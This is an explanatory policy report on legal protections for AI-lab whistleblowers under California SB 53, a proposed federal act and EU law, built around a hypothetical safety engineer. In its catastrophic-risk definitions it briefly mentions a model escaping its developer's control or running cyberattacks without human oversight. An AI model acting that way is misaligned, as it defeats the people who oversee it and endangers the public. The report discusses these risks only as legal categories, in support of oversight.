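The company must be a "frontier developer", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A lab that investors value at $1 billion could conceivably spend that much, but few labs of fifteen people could. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, according to the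 Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. More companies have probably crossed the threshold since. A small lab that only adapts another company's large model probably doesn't count, because it hasn't used that much computing power itself.

The employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to decide whether the requirement covers a few members of the safety team or a large share of the staff. The engineer has a good claim to qualify because she tests the model for dangerous behaviour. A customer support worker who notices criminals using the model probably doesn't qualify, and neither does a contractor.

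Narrow definitions like this can defeat many claims. After the Enron fraud, Congress protected employees who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases failed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of such a company, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

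Finally, the danger must be a "catastrophic risk". A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
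- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's concern might qualify if her model explained how to make a biological weapon, unless the same information was already public. A concern that the model helped a criminal carry out a cyberattack would not qualify, however large the attack, because a human would be directing it. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, which is hard to judge from a few transcripts.

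An early draft of SB 53 also covered contractors, advisers and board members. Legislators removed these groups in early September 2025, after companies raised concerns about trade secrets and bad publicity, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Employees who qualify can still report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, so "illusion" is too strong, but the law would protect few people at small labs.

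### What SB 53 requires of small and large developers

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

- not retaliate against qualifying employees, or use contracts to stop them from reporting;
- tell those employees about their rights;
- publish basic information about each new model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
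- not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework and give qualifying staff an anonymous way to report internally. Staff who use it get monthly updates. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, but anyone accused in a report does not see that report.

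If the example lab trained a large enough model, it would be barred from retaliating against the engineer but would not have to give her an independent person to report to. Its founders would also not face the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large developers. The state can fine any employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is small compared with a $140 million investment in a single model.

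An employee who sues need only show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also order the company to keep her on while the case continues, and must consider whether her dismissal would frighten her colleagues. The dismissed tester's colleagues couldn't tell why he had lost his job. A court could establish the reason in a case like his, although that may take years.

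Nobody knows yet how often employees use these protections. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly summary of employees' reports, which should provide the first official figures.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, proposed in the U.S. Senate, would cover far more people. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays for work, so the founders of the smallest lab would count. It would also cover contractors and former staff, and would protect reports to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement and Congress.

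The bill would also protect an employee who reports a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about responding, because the bill doesn't define them and an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. The words could also cause a problem at the example lab. When the engineer first warns the founders on Tuesday, they haven't failed to respond to anything, because nobody has told them about the danger before. On a strict reading, that warning might have no protection, while a second one on Thursday would.

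An employee who won a whistleblower case would get her job back, compensation, and twice the pay she had missed. How much that is worth depends on whether the court counts equity as pay. Suppose her salary is $250,000 a year and the case takes two years, during which $2.5 million of her equity would have vested. The doubled back pay would be $1 million if the court counted only salary, and $6 million if it also counted the equity.

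| What counts as pay | Pay missed in two years | Double back pay |
|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Salary and equity | $3 million | $6 million |

Gitau and colleagues consider the law on unvested equity unsettled and want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also point out that the bill does not address immigration status, so an engineer who depends on her employer for a visa might have to leave the country before winning her case. If she got her job back, she would return to a lab of fifteen people, including two she had just won a court case against.

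The bill is also weak on contracts. It would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower, but it wouldn't forbid the company to write one. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that employees often don't know such an agreement is unenforceable. US securities rules go further and forbid companies to impose an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC, even if it silences nobody. One company paid an $18 million penalty under those rules in fiscal year 2024. Both critiques of the bill come largely from people who campaign for whistleblowers, but these critics quote the bill accurately and want it to pass.

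Senator Grassley introduced the bill with five co-sponsors from both parties in May 2025, and it went to a committee. LegisLetter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends in early January, and Democrats then take over the majority, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Support from both parties should help, but someone would have to reintroduce the bill.

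### Attempts to override state law

Congress could also take away some of California's protection. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt failed later that year, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. President Trump then ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House again urged Congress to replace them with federal rules (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026)).

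The Great American AI Act, a draft that a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released in 2026, is narrower. It would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects SB 53 to be among the laws most affected. The draft has its own ban on retaliation, but it covers only employees who report violations of federal AI laws, so it would not protect the engineer for reporting a danger that breaks none of them.

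Section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it applies to every industry. But it protects only reports of illegal conduct, so it would be less useful if Congress removed the AI rules a company could break. A coalition of whistleblower groups made this argument in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), and refused to accept federal whistleblower protection in exchange for weaker state laws. SB 53 appears to remain in force for now.

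### European law and the fifty-worker threshold

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires private employers with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the sender within three months what it has done. Most smaller employers are exempt, but some, such as financial firms, are not. The example lab would need 35 more people before the requirement applied.

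The exemption harms the engineer less than it seems to, because an internal channel in such a small lab could not offer her anonymity or an independent listener. The Directive also lets her go straight to a public authority. In November 2025, the EU opened an online tool for reporting AI concerns securely, according to Transformer.

The Directive bans retaliation no matter how few workers an organization has. It covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, which none of the American laws and bills described above clearly does.

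However, the Directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain areas, where a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of that Act, from 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. The Act also requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. If the founders ignored the engineer's result and released such a model in Europe, they might be breaking the law, even though the same release would be legal in California.

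The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that much training would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded small lab could afford. But an engineer who works in San Francisco can't count on a European court to reinstate her, even if her employer sells its model in Europe.

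### Paying for information

The United States pays some whistleblowers a share of the money their information brings in. Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. If the SEC collects more than $1 million in penalties, it pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of them.

Whistleblowers' tips led to about 70 per cent of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The firm represents whistleblowers, and the total doesn't show how many would have come forward without a reward.

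Three studies come closer to measuring the effect:

- Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of those in healthcare, where the government is a major customer and rewards are often available, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too.
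- Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), compared companies for which the SEC's rewards were new with companies that state reward laws already covered. They estimated that the SEC programme made accounting fraud 12 to 22 per cent less likely. This is stronger evidence because it compares changes over time, but nobody can count frauds that stay hidden.
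- Jetson Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, examined spending by Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, before and after successful lawsuits. He estimated that settlements worth $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring further fraud. He chose successful cases, so the average lawsuit probably saves less.

Together, these studies are good evidence that rewards expose and deter financial fraud. Little of this evidence applies to AI safety, because whistleblowers are paid a share of the penalty, and a dangerous but legal release incurs no penalty.

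Suppose the lab had broken a law and paid a penalty of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, but 30 per cent of that penalty would be $300,000. The engineer has $3.75 million of unvested equity, more than twelve times as much. For a reward to match her equity, the penalty would have to reach $12.5 million if the reward were 30 per cent, or $37.5 million if it were 10 per cent.

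She might keep her job, and her report might lead nowhere. If she put the chance of dismissal at one in three and the chance of a $1 million penalty at one in ten, her expected loss would be $1.25 million and her expected reward $30,000. A reward of that size would influence only someone who had little equity or had already decided to leave.

Whistleblower rewards can work for safety when the penalties are large. In 2021 the American car safety regulator paid a former Hyundai engineer more than $24 million for information about engine defects and slow recalls. But he was reporting violations of the law, and the company was big enough to pay the penalties. Gitau and colleagues suggest fining AI companies up to 1 per cent of their worldwide revenue for retaliating against whistleblowers, but a lab with no revenue would pay nothing.

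A small reward may even discourage reporting. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked about 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules, and found that offering money could sometimes reduce reporting. People who would have spoken from a sense of duty may not want others to think they did it for the money. The employees were responding to hypothetical situations, but the result matters for AI staff because many of them have moral reasons to speak.

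### Objections to legal protection

Companies worry most about trade secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a rival could hire an employee and obtain the company's methods under the guise of whistleblowing. Publishing a dangerous capability could also help criminals reproduce it. Because of these risks, the Institute for Law & AI suggests protecting reports only if they go to a secure government office or hotline.

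Most of the American protections described here exclude disclosures to the press, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests. An engineer who tells a founder about a concern reveals nothing to outsiders. The bigger gap is in protection for employees. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who tells the government about a danger that breaks no law may still be sued over her evidence.

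Employers also fear reports made in bad faith. Someone who expects to lose his job for poor work could raise a safety concern so that his dismissal looks like retaliation. This tactic is more attractive in California, where section 1102.5 presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. The employer can rebut the presumption, and the employee still needs reasonable cause for his concern. But a lab of fifteen people may have no written record of his poor work and no money for a long case. Founders can reduce this burden by writing down problems with an employee's work when they first notice them.

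Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. If the law protected only people who turn out to be right, it would silence the engineer, who is unsure whether her result matters. Protecting reasonable mistakes means that a lab will sometimes spend time and money on a false alarm, but this usually does much less harm than missing a danger. The EU Directive draws the line at deliberate falsehood and requires member states to penalize people who knowingly make false reports.

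Executives also fear that legal protection will make their companies unmanageable, with staff taking ordinary disagreements to a regulator before anyone has discussed them. Rewards could encourage this, since an employee who helps fix a problem quietly earns nothing. The SEC's rules partly offset that incentive. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as if she had made it on the day she told the company. Using the company's own channel can also increase her award. Most award winners did report internally first.

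Legal protection could still make conversations inside a small lab more guarded. A founder who hears that the engineer is making a "protected disclosure" may call a lawyer instead of asking how she ran the test. She would probably do better to describe the result in plain words first, since the law doesn't require her to use legal terms and she won't need its protection if the founders listen.
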